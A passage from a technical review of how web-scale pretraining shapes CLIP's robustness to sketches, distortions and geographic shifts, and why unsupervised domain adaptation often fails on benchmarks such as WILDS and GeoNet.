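Web-scale robustness is partly generalisation and partly prior exposure. CLIP can recognise a drawing even if its pretraining data contained nothing similar, but its accuracy on drawings and paintings drops by more than half if pretraining includes almost no pictures in such styles. This matters when comparing pretraining with adaptation, because pretraining on millions of captioned sketches gives a backbone something close to labelled images of the target style, whereas adaptation uses only unlabelled ones.

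### Measuring closeness to the training data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked how closely test images resemble CLIP's training data. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures on which researchers train open versions of CLIP. For a test image $t$ and a training set $\mathcal{D}$, the nearest-neighbour similarity is

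$$s(t,\mathcal{D})=\max_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\cos\big(f(t),f(x)\big),$$

where $f$ gives the features from a CLIP image encoder. An exact copy in the training set gives a similarity of 1. The features reflect both subject and style, so the nearest neighbour of a sketched dog is usually another sketched dog.

Accuracy rose steadily with this similarity. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close match in the training data (similarity about 0.38) and up to 69% of those with a duplicate there.

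Duplicates alone can't explain much of CLIP's accuracy, because only 3.1% of the sketches had a near duplicate in LAION-400M. If accuracy on those sketches fell from 69% to 35%, overall accuracy would drop by about one point. The correlation also doesn't show that similar training images cause the higher accuracy. The web has more pictures of common objects, and a typical drawing of a common object may be easy to recognise anyway. To separate these explanations, the team had to retrain CLIP without the similar images.

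### Removing the closest matches

Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with a deduplicated, 200-million-image version of LAION and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the nearest ImageNet training image was. If the nearest ImageNet image to a drawn dog had a similarity of 0.6, for example, they deleted every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that drawing, whether it was a copy or just another drawn dog. They then trained CLIP from scratch on each reduced set. The table shows zero-shot accuracy in per cent.

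| LAION images removed | Number | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Removing the closest matches lowered CLIP's accuracy by 5.4 points on the sketches and by 3.4 on ImageNet-R's mixed renditions. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on photographs, would be expected to recognise about 14% of the sketches. CLIP still recognised 44.8%, although its training data was no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP learns more general features from a large and diverse dataset, and that close matches explain only a small part of its advantage.

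They did not claim to have removed sketches as a style. Drawings of other animals and objects remained in the training data, and it was unclear what counts as a sketch. A tattoo or a small drawing on a photographed mug could qualify.

### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) took on this harder task in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They were concerned with domain contamination, which occurs when the pretraining data contains images in the style of a test set that is supposed to be unfamiliar. For example, a drawing of a cat can contaminate a test on drawings of dogs, even if it resembles none of the test images. They grouped sketches, paintings, clip art and similar pictures together as renditions.

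To find renditions among 200 million images, they built a domain classifier:

1. An annotator labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The main criterion was texture. A picture that keeps the fine texture of its subject is natural, and one with flat or simplified texture is a rendition. Collages and tattoos on visible skin are ambiguous.
2. The team trained classifiers based on CLIP on 13,000 of these images and kept the rest for validation and testing. A fine-tuned CLIP model with three classes was best at finding photographs, and a model that separates renditions from everything else was best at finding renditions.
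3. They set each confidence threshold so that 98% of the validation images it accepted were correct. These strict thresholds accepted only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions, but LAION is large enough to allow for this loss.

The result was LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, nearly all photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. At 98% precision, LAION-Natural may still contain about a million images that aren't photographs. Any stray drawings would help CLIP recognise renditions, so the measured effect of removing renditions from the training data is, if anything, too small.

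The test sets needed cleaning too. The annotator found 101 natural images among 1,000 images from DomainNet's paintings, and 111 renditions among 1,000 from its photographs. A model that has seen only photographs can therefore get credit for recognising paintings when it has actually recognised mislabelled photographs.

The team trained CLIP from scratch on four sets of 57 million images. The table shows mean accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

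| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing 13 million training photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a point. On most of the rendition test sets, CLIP trained only on photographs reached about 40% of the accuracy of CLIP trained on equally many random LAION images. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so more photographs of the same kind would probably not close the gap. However, many web-scale models are trained on far larger datasets than the experiment tested.

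The objects shown in photographs and renditions may also differ, and the experiment did not control for this. If the model learned about some objects mainly from drawings, removing the drawings would remove those objects as well as the style. This effect was probably small, because accuracy on photographs did not fall.

A modest number of renditions seems to provide most of the benefit. By the domain classifier's estimates, the random LAION sample contained between 4.5 and 8 million renditions, yet training on it gave results within about a point of training on the set with 13 million. The ambiguous images in the random sample may also have helped.

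Photographs also help models recognise drawings, but much less efficiently than renditions do. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to training sets with different numbers of photographs, the sets with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. They recommend between one and three photographs per rendition for the best overall balance, although a figure caption in the same paper reverses the ratio.

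### Why the two results are compatible

The 2023 experiment removed individual drawings that resembled test drawings but kept others in the same style. When the team later ran the domain classifier on the data pruned for all six test sets, they found at least 11 million renditions, down from about 16 million before pruning. The CLIP model that still recognised 44% of the sketches had therefore been trained on millions of drawings and paintings, though none very similar to the test images.

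Both sets of measurements can be right, but the later results change the explanation. In 2023 the team credited the size and diversity of the training data in general. For accuracy on drawings and paintings, the most important part of that diversity is evidently having drawings and paintings in the training data. The effects of the two kinds of removal can't be subtracted from each other, because the training sets differ in size and the accuracies come from different test sets.

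Together, the experiments also suggest how CLIP might recognise a drawn dog without having seen a similar drawing. It may combine what it has learned from photographs of dogs with what it has learned from drawings of other subjects. Researchers call this compositional generalisation.

### Combining a known style with a known object

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* using small training sets they fully controlled. They trained CLIP on captioned photographs plus selected styles and classes from DomainNet. Every test used sketches of the same set of classes, which had appeared in training as photographs, and CLIP had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes.

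| Pictures added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1 |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| Four other styles and sketches that include the test classes | 44.3 |

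The best training combination without sketches of the test classes reached 36.9%, which closes 70% of the gap between training on photographs alone and training that includes such sketches. Training with clip art, paintings and the other two styles, but no sketches of any class, closed 43% of the gap. CLIP can therefore combine a known style with a known object, but not as well as if it had seen the two together.

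Sketches of other DomainNet classes brought no benefit, and they lowered accuracy by two points when the four other styles were present. Kempf and colleagues suspect that CLIP learns a shortcut: if its training data includes sketches of only some of the classes on the list, it may learn to assign every sketch to one of those classes. Sketches of classes outside the list teach the style without making CLIP more likely to choose any of the wrong answers.

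Combination failed almost completely for DomainNet's quick drawings. CLIP recognised 50.7% of drawings from classes it had seen in this style, but 1.7% of those from other classes. The gap remained when captions didn't name the style (46.2% and 0.7%), so naming it was not the cause. With these neutral captions, the final features of quick drawings overlapped with those of other pictures, but the features in earlier layers were less alike. Overlap in the final features, which DANN is designed to produce, was not enough for transfer here.

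Kempf and colleagues propose that compositional generalisation also explains why CLIP did so well after the 2023 pruning, though they say other factors could contribute. Their base datasets had between about 0.5 million and 10 million images, so the results may not carry over exactly to web-scale training.

At a larger scale, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP models on new combinations of objects. The models, pretrained on up to 400 million images, had to find the picture that matched a caption. In 17% to 44% of the test cases, depending on the model, every object had appeared in pretraining but never all of them together. CLIP found the right picture about as often in these cases as with familiar combinations.

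Its success depended on how often each object had appeared separately. If $f(o_i)$ is the number of pretraining images with object $o_i$, the useful predictor was the geometric mean

$$f_{\text{avg}}=\big(f(o_1)\,f(o_2)\cdots f(o_n)\big)^{1/n}.$$

If one object appeared a million times and another a hundred times, this mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. The rare object therefore limits performance.

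The combinations may be less new than they seem, because Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object as present only if the caption named it and an automatic tagger also found it in the picture. They could therefore have missed objects that appeared together. They studied only objects, because styles are harder to tag automatically. Their result makes compositional generalisation at web scale more plausible, but they did not test it for drawings.

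### Images that CLIP already matches to their labels

Similar pictures in pretraining may not help if their captions don't mention the object. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, therefore measured how well CLIP had learned each test image. Their alignment score is the cosine similarity, before fine-tuning, between CLIP's features for the image and its features for a phrase naming the correct class. Their alignment hypothesis is that accuracy after fine-tuning will be high if and only if this score is high.

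They tested it on DomainBed, a standard collection of five test sets for domain generalisation. These are Office-Home, DomainNet, PACS (seven classes in four styles), VLCS (photographs from four older datasets) and TerraIncognita (camera-trap pictures of ten classes from four locations). In each test, the model trains on all but one of a test set's domains and then classifies images from the remaining one.

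The alignment score predicted accuracy much better than nearest-neighbour similarity to the pretraining data did. Groups of images split by similarity differed in accuracy by about 6 points on average, while groups split by alignment differed by more than 25 points for the best methods.

The team discarded images scoring below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the picture often contained the object's name in writing. They called the remaining images well matched if they scored at least 0.21 and poorly matched otherwise. The table shows mean accuracy. CLIPood, the best single method on average, combines the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and uses CLIP's text features during training. The oracle was trained on 80% of the images from every setting, including the target.

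| | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the sources | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Oracle | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood fell 6.3 points short of the oracle on well-matched images and 18.7 points short on poorly matched ones. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly rely on features learned during pretraining and rarely learn new general features from the source images.

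### Is the split circular?

One objection is that low accuracy on poorly matched images might show only that a fine-tuned model keeps many of zero-shot CLIP's mistakes. The split is based on the alignment score, which is an image's similarity to its correct class. Zero-shot CLIP chooses a class using the same similarity measure, so it is more likely to misclassify images with low scores.

We can check this with Teterwak and colleagues' counts for PACS, which show how many images zero-shot CLIP classified correctly and how CLIPood classified those same images.

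| PACS images | Zero-shot mistakes that CLIPood corrected | Correct zero-shot answers that CLIPood kept |
|---|---|---|
| Well matched | 70 of 211 (33%) | 8,231 of 8,410 (98%) |
| Poorly matched | 62 of 160 (39%) | 890 of 905 (98%) |

Among images with the same zero-shot result, alignment made almost no difference. CLIPood did worse on the poorly matched images because zero-shot CLIP had already misclassified 15% of them, compared with 2% of the well-matched images. The objection therefore holds on PACS. Fine-tuning still appears to have helped on poorly matched images, where it corrected 62 zero-shot mistakes and introduced 15 new ones, while on well-matched images it corrected 70 and introduced 179. PACS is an easy test set with few classes, and the relation may differ on harder ones.

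Most of the poorly matched images are recognisable, since the oracle, which uses target labels, classified 75.8% of them correctly. But it was 15 points less accurate on them than on well-matched images, compared with a drop of 28 points for CLIPood. About half of CLIPood's drop therefore occurs even when target labels are available.

Wrong labels probably explain some of that half. Teterwak and colleagues found that 12% of sampled Office-Home labels and 23% of TerraIncognita labels were wrong in the 0.15 to 0.20 range, which the study kept. The poorly matched images also seem hard for backbones that never learned from text. On Office-Home, a fine-tuned DINOv2 fell from 87.4% to 58.9% between the same two groups.

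The rest of the gap comes largely from one test set:

| Poorly matched images | CLIPood | Oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 33.9 | 48.8 | 14.9 |
| Office-Home | 63.9 | 61.9 | −2.0 |
| PACS | 87.2 | 92.9 | 5.7 |
| TerraIncognita | 19.9 | 83.2 | 63.3 |
| VLCS | 80.7 | 92.4 | 11.7 |

TerraIncognita accounts for two thirds of the average gap. Without it, CLIPood trails the oracle by 7.6 points on poorly matched images and by 0.4 on well-matched ones, so the pattern still holds but is weaker. CLIPood was also 30 points behind the oracle on TerraIncognita's well-matched images, so poor alignment isn't the only problem there. The oracle was trained on labelled pictures from the same cameras. Camera traps often take several nearly identical pictures in a row, so some of the oracle's training images may have been almost the same as its test images.

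On Office-Home, CLIPood beat the oracle on both groups, so the oracle is a useful reference but not a strict upper limit. This may be because the oracle used ordinary fine-tuning, which can damage CLIP's features.

None of the methods in this comparison saw target images, so the results don't show what adaptation would do. On PACS, self-training could start from mostly correct predictions even for poorly matched images. On TerraIncognita, zero-shot CLIP classified only 4.5% of the poorly matched images correctly and CLIPood 19.9%, so most pseudo-labels would be wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on quick drawings started similarly low, and adapting with minimum class confusion made it much worse. Adaptation may therefore be least reliable on the images where it could help most.

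### Making CLIP forget a style

Training CLIP from scratch on data that excludes a style takes a lot of compute. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used about 8,000 GPU hours for 28 fairly small models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to make an existing CLIP model forget DomainNet. It uses gradient reversal, as in DANN, to make the features of DomainNet images indistinguishable from those of random noise. At the same time, the model continues training on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other knowledge. The middle column shows the effect of this continued training alone.

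| | Original CLIP | Continued training | With unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet quick drawings | 12.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |

Accuracy fell by 11.7 points on DomainNet's sketches and 7.4 points on its photographs, but by less than a point on ImageNet-Sketch. The procedure seems to have damaged features that matter for DomainNet in particular, without removing CLIP's ability to recognise sketches. It is an easy way to make a test harder, but a poor substitute for using a backbone that was never trained on sketches.

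Son and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset on how unfamiliar its images and class names were relative to ImageNet. Accuracy after fine-tuning fell as this score rose, with a correlation of −0.76. The correlation was −0.61 for class names alone and only −0.10 for images alone, so unfamiliar classes seem to have mattered more than an unfamiliar appearance. The score measures distance from ImageNet, not from CLIP's pretraining data, so it is a better guide to where fine-tuning on ImageNet is risky than to what CLIP has never seen.

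### Distortions that are rare on the web

Another approach is to create images that a web-scale collection is unlikely to contain. ImageNet-C, an older test set, adds blur, noise and compression errors to photographs, but blurred and compressed pictures are common on the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six stranger distortions. One turns a picture into a mosaic of other pictures, another turns it into a pattern of short vertical lines, and a third shifts strips and colours so that it looks glitched. The other three cover the picture with geometric shapes, cover it with small patches of other photographs, or change its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five strengths, and the task is to choose among 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair.

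The table compares EVA-G, the best model on average, with the best human participant. The last two columns show a CLIP model, ViT-H, before and after fine-tuning on labelled images with the same distortions.

| | EVA-G | Best human | ViT-H | ViT-H after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 58.0 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 55.3 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.7 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
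| Checkerboard | 97.2 | 63.4 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mean | 67.5 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 87.7 |

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet averaged 19.9%, so strong pretraining more than tripled accuracy on distortions that the models had probably seldom or never seen. This is better evidence of generalisation than CLIP's results on sketches. EVA-G also beat the best of 19 people by 12 points on average. However, the people saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds, and they did better than EVA-G on mosaics, vertical lines and glitches.

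It is less certain how unfamiliar the distortions are. Li and colleagues measured the distance between each test set's features and LAION's, and found about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C, where 0 means identical distributions. But any severe distortion would shift the features even if the web contained examples of it, and photo mosaics and glitch art do exist online.

Pretraining can also give a model relevant practice without including the exact distortion. EVA's pretraining includes filling in hidden parts of pictures, which Li and colleagues suggest may help explain the models' success when shapes or stickers cover an object. It can't be the whole reason, because BEiT-v2 was also trained this way and reached only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

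A larger web collection didn't guarantee a better result either. A ViT-B pretrained on LAION's captioned images averaged 36.4%, compared with 47.1% for one pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, though the LAION model divides images into coarser patches.

Fine-tuning on 336,000 labelled, distorted images raised ViT-H's accuracy from 57.3% to 87.7%. The distorted images therefore still contained enough information to avoid most of the errors, but pretraining had not taught the model to use it. Li and colleagues did not test whether unlabelled distorted images could have produced part of this 30-point gain.

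## Which distribution shifts does pretraining leave unsolved?

Pretraining does little for a classifier that has learned a misleading pattern from its labelled source images. If nearly every cat in those images is indoors, fine-tuning will teach even a strong backbone to treat a sofa as evidence of a cat. Pretraining helps much more when the target images contain something the source images never did, such as night scenes. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) separated these two kinds of failure and tested each. Shifts between hospitals, cameras and countries often combine both kinds, and adaptation has repaired only a few of these shifts.

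### Extrapolation and dataset bias

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift out-of-support if the target contains images that could not reasonably have come from the source. For example, a classifier trained on daytime photographs has to extrapolate to photographs taken at night. In an in-support shift, every target image could have come from the source, and only the proportions differ. Suppose 90% of the source cats are indoors and 90% of the source dogs are outdoors, and the target reverses this. The source already contains some outdoor cats and indoor dogs, so the target has no new kinds of image. The classifier fails because the setting, which was a useful clue in the source, is now misleading. A change in class frequencies alone is also an in-support shift.

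Logistic regression, the simplest kind of classifier, shows why pretraining might help with one kind of shift and not the other. With weights $w$, inputs $x$ and labels $y=\pm1$, training minimises

$$L(w)=\sum_{(x,y)}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x}\big).$$

The gradient for one image is $-y\,x/(1+e^{y\,w^\top x})$, which is a multiple of $x$. Gradient descent can therefore change $w$ only along directions that occur in the source images, and the initial weights survive along all others. If the loss has a minimum and the learning rate is suitable, training ends at

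$$\hat w=w^*+P_\perp w_{\text{init}}.$$

Here $w^*$ depends only on the source data, and $P_\perp w_{\text{init}}$ is the part of the initial weights at right angles to every source image. Pretraining can affect the result only through $P_\perp w_{\text{init}}$.

For example, let $x_1$ describe the animal's shape, $x_2$ the setting, such as a sofa, and $x_3$ the effects of darkness. Pretraining might have produced a weight of 0 on $x_2$ and a helpful weight on $x_3$. All source pictures show daylight, so $x_3$ is always 0 and fine-tuning does not change its weight. But the setting helps to predict the source labels, so fine-tuning moves the weight on $x_2$ to the value it would have reached from a random start, which removes the benefit of pretraining for that feature.

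The same factor $x$ did harm in Kumar and colleagues' two-layer network. Logistic regression has only one layer, so the surviving weights remain useful.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to deep networks. They change their features during training, and they can often fit every training image, in which case the loss has no minimum. The theorem also doesn't account for how many examples a model needs. A pretrained network might learn more from the few outdoor cats in the source data than one trained from scratch would. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also count this as extrapolation, which makes their rule harder to refute.

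### Testing the distinction on real images

Pretrained models are usually more accurate on every distribution, so a fair test has to separate robustness from general accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this with a measure called effective robustness. When the target accuracy of networks trained from scratch is plotted against their source accuracy, the points tend to fall along a line. A model's effective robustness is how far its target accuracy lies above that line. For example, if a model has 80% accuracy on photographs and the line predicts 30% on sketches, but the model reaches 45%, its effective robustness is 15 points.

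They fitted the line to 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared 55 pretrained networks against it. On ImageNet-Sketch, some pretrained models were far above the line. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble the original, no pretrained model was more than 1.8 points above it. The largest pretrained model had a billion weights and was trained on two billion captioned images.

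For a more controlled test, they altered ImageNet in four ways and fine-tuned two pretrained ViT-B/32 models, one of them CLIP:

| Change | Type of shift | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| A colour tint matches the class in the source but not in the target | In-support | Close to zero |
| Class frequencies differ | In-support | Close to zero |
| A random tint appears only in the target | Out-of-support | Substantial |
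| Target pictures are upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

The result for the misleading tint stayed near zero as the strength of the pattern varied, and the findings were similar across three fine-tuning methods.

Natural shifts follow this rule less closely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet images from those in each target set, then used it to split each target set into images that look like ImageNet and images that look unfamiliar. On the sketches and ImageNet-R, pretraining increased effective robustness much more for the unfamiliar half. On ImageNet-V2, it increased very little for either half. They suggest that ImageNet-V2's images are harder rather than less familiar. An unfamiliar appearance therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for pretraining to improve effective robustness.

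### What 64 images can do

If pretraining handles extrapolation, it matters more that the fine-tuning set is unbiased than that it is large or varied. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits. There, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier can use a person's sex as a clue, which makes it do badly on blond men.

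Researchers took 32 portraits of women and used an image editor to give each a copy with the opposite hair colour. Only hair colour consistently distinguished the classes in the resulting 64 images. CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA showed very little effective robustness, measured here by accuracy on the group it recognised worst. CLIP fine-tuned on the 64 images had high accuracy and effective robustness, even though the set contained no men.

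Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust, but much less accurate, even with many more pairs. The small set worked because CLIP could extend what it learned from women to men. Choosing equal numbers of blond and non-blond women and men worked less well than editing. But the approach depends on being able to change only the class, which is easier with hair colour than with a tumour.

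The two remedies also corrected mistakes on largely different satellite images from later years. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested starting from CLIP's ResNet-50 and, separately, retraining only the last layer of a network on equal numbers of images from each region. Each remedy improved accuracy in the worst region beyond what the line predicted, and combining them improved it most.

### Adaptation on slides, satellites and camera traps

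Unlabelled target images could in principle correct a misleading pattern, as self-training did in Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues' simple model. But results on practical shifts have been much less encouraging.

The broadest test is WILDS 2.0, in which Sagawa and colleagues added unlabelled data to the original WILDS collection in 2021. The table shows their image classification results, averaged over several runs. CORAL aligns the averages and covariances of source and target features. FixMatch and Noisy Student use self-training with heavily altered images, and SwAV uses contrastive pretraining on the unlabelled images.

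| | Tumour slides, new hospital (accuracy) | Satellite images, later years (accuracy in worst region) | Camera traps, new cameras (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| Plain pseudo-labels | 67.7 | 33.7 | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
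| Training with true labels for the extra images | not tested | 58.7 | 44.0 |

Only Noisy Student and SwAV improved on source-only training, and only on tissue slides and satellite images. On the slides, source-only accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, so SwAV's gain of 9.4 points is more convincing than Noisy Student's 4.7. Standard data augmentation had already raised source-only accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, partly because random colour changes imitate differences in staining.

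Faulty code probably doesn't explain the failures, because all the methods except CORAL beat source-only training when Sagawa and colleagues ran them on DomainNet's shift from photographs to sketches. They also chose the methods' settings using labelled images from other unfamiliar domains, an advantage many users lack.

The last row shows how much information the methods left unused. The extra satellite images raised accuracy in the worst region by 23.9 points when used with their true labels, while the best method without labels gained 3.0 points.

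The self-training methods differ in how often they revise their labels. Noisy Student fully trains a teacher on the source data before labelling anything, then replaces the labels only occasionally. FixMatch and plain pseudo-labelling start labelling immediately and revise the labels with every batch. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that revising them this often is harmful.

Adaptation did no better when models had to estimate household wealth from satellite images of new countries. Every adaptation method scored below source-only training, although all of them had unlabelled images from the target countries. DANN lowered the correlation between predicted and measured wealth from 0.49 to 0.33.

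Many of the WILDS 2.0 models started from ImageNet weights, which is weak pretraining by present standards. Kim and colleagues used much stronger backbones on the same camera traps, but scored them by accuracy:

| | ConvNeXt-XL | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| DANN | 66.2 | 68.4 |
| CDAN | 82.5 | 81.5 |
| AFN | 79.7 | 78.9 |
| MDD | 82.5 | 81.1 |
| MCC | 79.8 | 79.5 |

On camera traps, better pretraining helped: replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-XL added 10.8 points without using any target images. The best adaptation methods then raised ConvNeXt-XL's score by one point, while DANN lowered it by 15.3.

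CDAN may have avoided DANN's drop in performance because it takes the predicted classes into account. But neither study tested adaptation to the test cameras. Kim and colleagues' unlabelled images came from 32 cameras and their test images from 48 others, and WILDS 2.0 has no unlabelled images from its test cameras either. Both results are therefore closer to domain generalisation with extra unlabelled images than to true domain adaptation.

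### Photographs from two continents

GeoPlaces does provide unlabelled images from the target region, and adaptation still failed. In UDA-Bench, all four methods that Kalluri and colleagues tried lowered accuracy on Asian scenes with each of the three supervised backbones:

| Pretraining images | Source-only | MemSAC | MDD | ToAlign | DALN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 34.6 | 33.0 | 30.8 | 30.4 | 26.9 |
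| Places-205 | 42.0 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| iNaturalist | 31.5 | 30.0 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 24.7 |

With self-supervised pretraining, MemSAC lowered accuracy in eight of nine cases and raised it by 0.6 points in the other.

The test set comes from an earlier study, *GeoNet* (Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker, 2023), which also includes object photographs from the two regions. *GeoNet* tested eight adaptation methods with a ResNet-50, adapting from each region to the other on both scenes and objects. All 32 results were worse than with source-only training. On scenes, the best adaptation method scored 34.7% in Asia, compared with 36.3% without adaptation and 49.6% for a model trained on labelled Asian images.

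They divide the shift into three parts. If $b$ is the background of an image, $f$ its main objects and $y$ its class, and background and objects are independent within each class, then

$$P(b,f,y)=P(b\mid y)\,P(f\mid y)\,P(y).$$

The background can differ between Asian and American pictures, as when a kitchen has different surroundings. The objects themselves can look different, as castles and candles do. Class frequencies can differ too, since railway stations and monasteries are more common in the Asian pictures and baseball stadiums are more common in the American ones. An adaptation method that learns to ignore the background would discard useful evidence, because the surroundings help identify a scene.

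Stronger pretraining did little to close the accuracy gap between some domains. In UDA-Bench, replacing ResNet-50 with Swin reduced the gap on DomainNet's clip art from 37.0 to 30.5 points, but it reduced the gap between American and Asian scenes only from 21.1 to 20.6. Accuracy on Asian scenes rose from 36.1% to 42.5%, but accuracy on American scenes rose almost as much. The gap between bird photographs and drawings did not shrink either.

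Pretraining on larger collections did not close the geographic gap in GeoNet. Backbones pretrained on 400 million captioned images or 3.6 billion Instagram pictures still performed worse on Asian images after fine-tuning on American images than after fine-tuning on Asian ones. An Asian castle may be new to a classifier trained on American pictures, and pretraining can help only if the pretraining images included such castles. Kalluri and colleagues note that most pictures on photo-sharing sites are American.

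### Are class frequencies to blame?

Different class frequencies are a likely reason for adaptation's failures, as in the example of 80% cats and 20% dogs. Kalluri and colleagues measured their effect with a version of GeoNet that has similar numbers of images in every class. The loss of accuracy between America and Asia fell from 20.1 to 12.9 points on scenes and from 19.4 to 15.4 on objects, so class frequencies explain at most about a third of the loss on scenes and a fifth on objects. The true shares may be smaller, since the balanced version also drops about a quarter of the classes, which makes the task easier. The comparison used source-only classifiers, so we can't tell from it why adaptation did harm.

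A more direct test changes only the target's class frequencies. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) did this with 14 datasets of images, text and tables. It drew new target frequencies at random, at several levels of severity, to create 560 source-target pairs, and tested 13 methods. On images, the methods often beat source-only training when the frequencies changed little. Under severe changes, all the popular methods except Noisy Student tended to do worse than source-only training.

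The same study tested a correction that works with almost any adaptation method:

1. Before each pass through the data, draw equal numbers of source images from every class.
2. Do the same for the target, using the classifier's current predictions in place of labels.
3. After training, estimate the target's class frequencies $\hat p_j$. The simplest estimate is the average prediction on target images.
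4. Multiply each predicted probability $f_j$ by the estimated frequency and rescale:

$$f'_j=\frac{\hat p_j f_j}{\sum_k \hat p_k f_k}.$$

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs gives a picture a 55% chance of showing a cat and a 45% chance of showing a dog, but the target animals are 20% cats and 80% dogs. Multiplying each probability by that animal's share of the target gives 0.11 for cat and 0.36 for dog, so the corrected probability of a cat is 0.11/0.47, or about 23%.

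This correction often added 2 to 10 points when frequencies changed a lot, and made a difference of less than half a point when they did not change. It also did better than methods designed for the problem, including reweighted versions of DANN and CDAN, which often failed to beat source-only training. Garg and colleagues used fairly small networks, some pretrained on ImageNet and others not pretrained, so the gain may differ for web-scale models. Sharma and Tapadiva's class-balanced adjustment for blood cells suggests that the principle still applies to modern frozen backbones.

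Class frequencies can't explain every failure. Garg and colleagues list the tumour slides among the datasets where frequencies differ little or not at all, yet DANN lost 13.6 points on them in WILDS 2.0. In GeoPlaces, the Asian training images came from Flickr with labels taken from users' tags, while the Asian test images were labelled by hand, so adaptation may have adjusted the classifier to the wrong kind of picture. But adaptation from Asia to America also failed, even though the American training and test images both came from the hand-labelled collection.

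### Specialist backbones at new cameras

Even a large specialist backbone such as BioCLIP 2 is reliable at some camera traps and not at others. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested it without further training at 546 cameras. They cropped each picture to the animal, gave the model a list of the local species and weighted every species equally in the accuracy score. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was between 50% and 80% at another 162.

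They then fine-tuned the model on each camera's own labelled pictures and tested it on the following period. This is supervised training, so it should be easier than unsupervised adaptation. Yet at 20 cameras chosen to cover the range of accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%. Accuracy fell at every camera, in one case from 66.0% to 11.4%.

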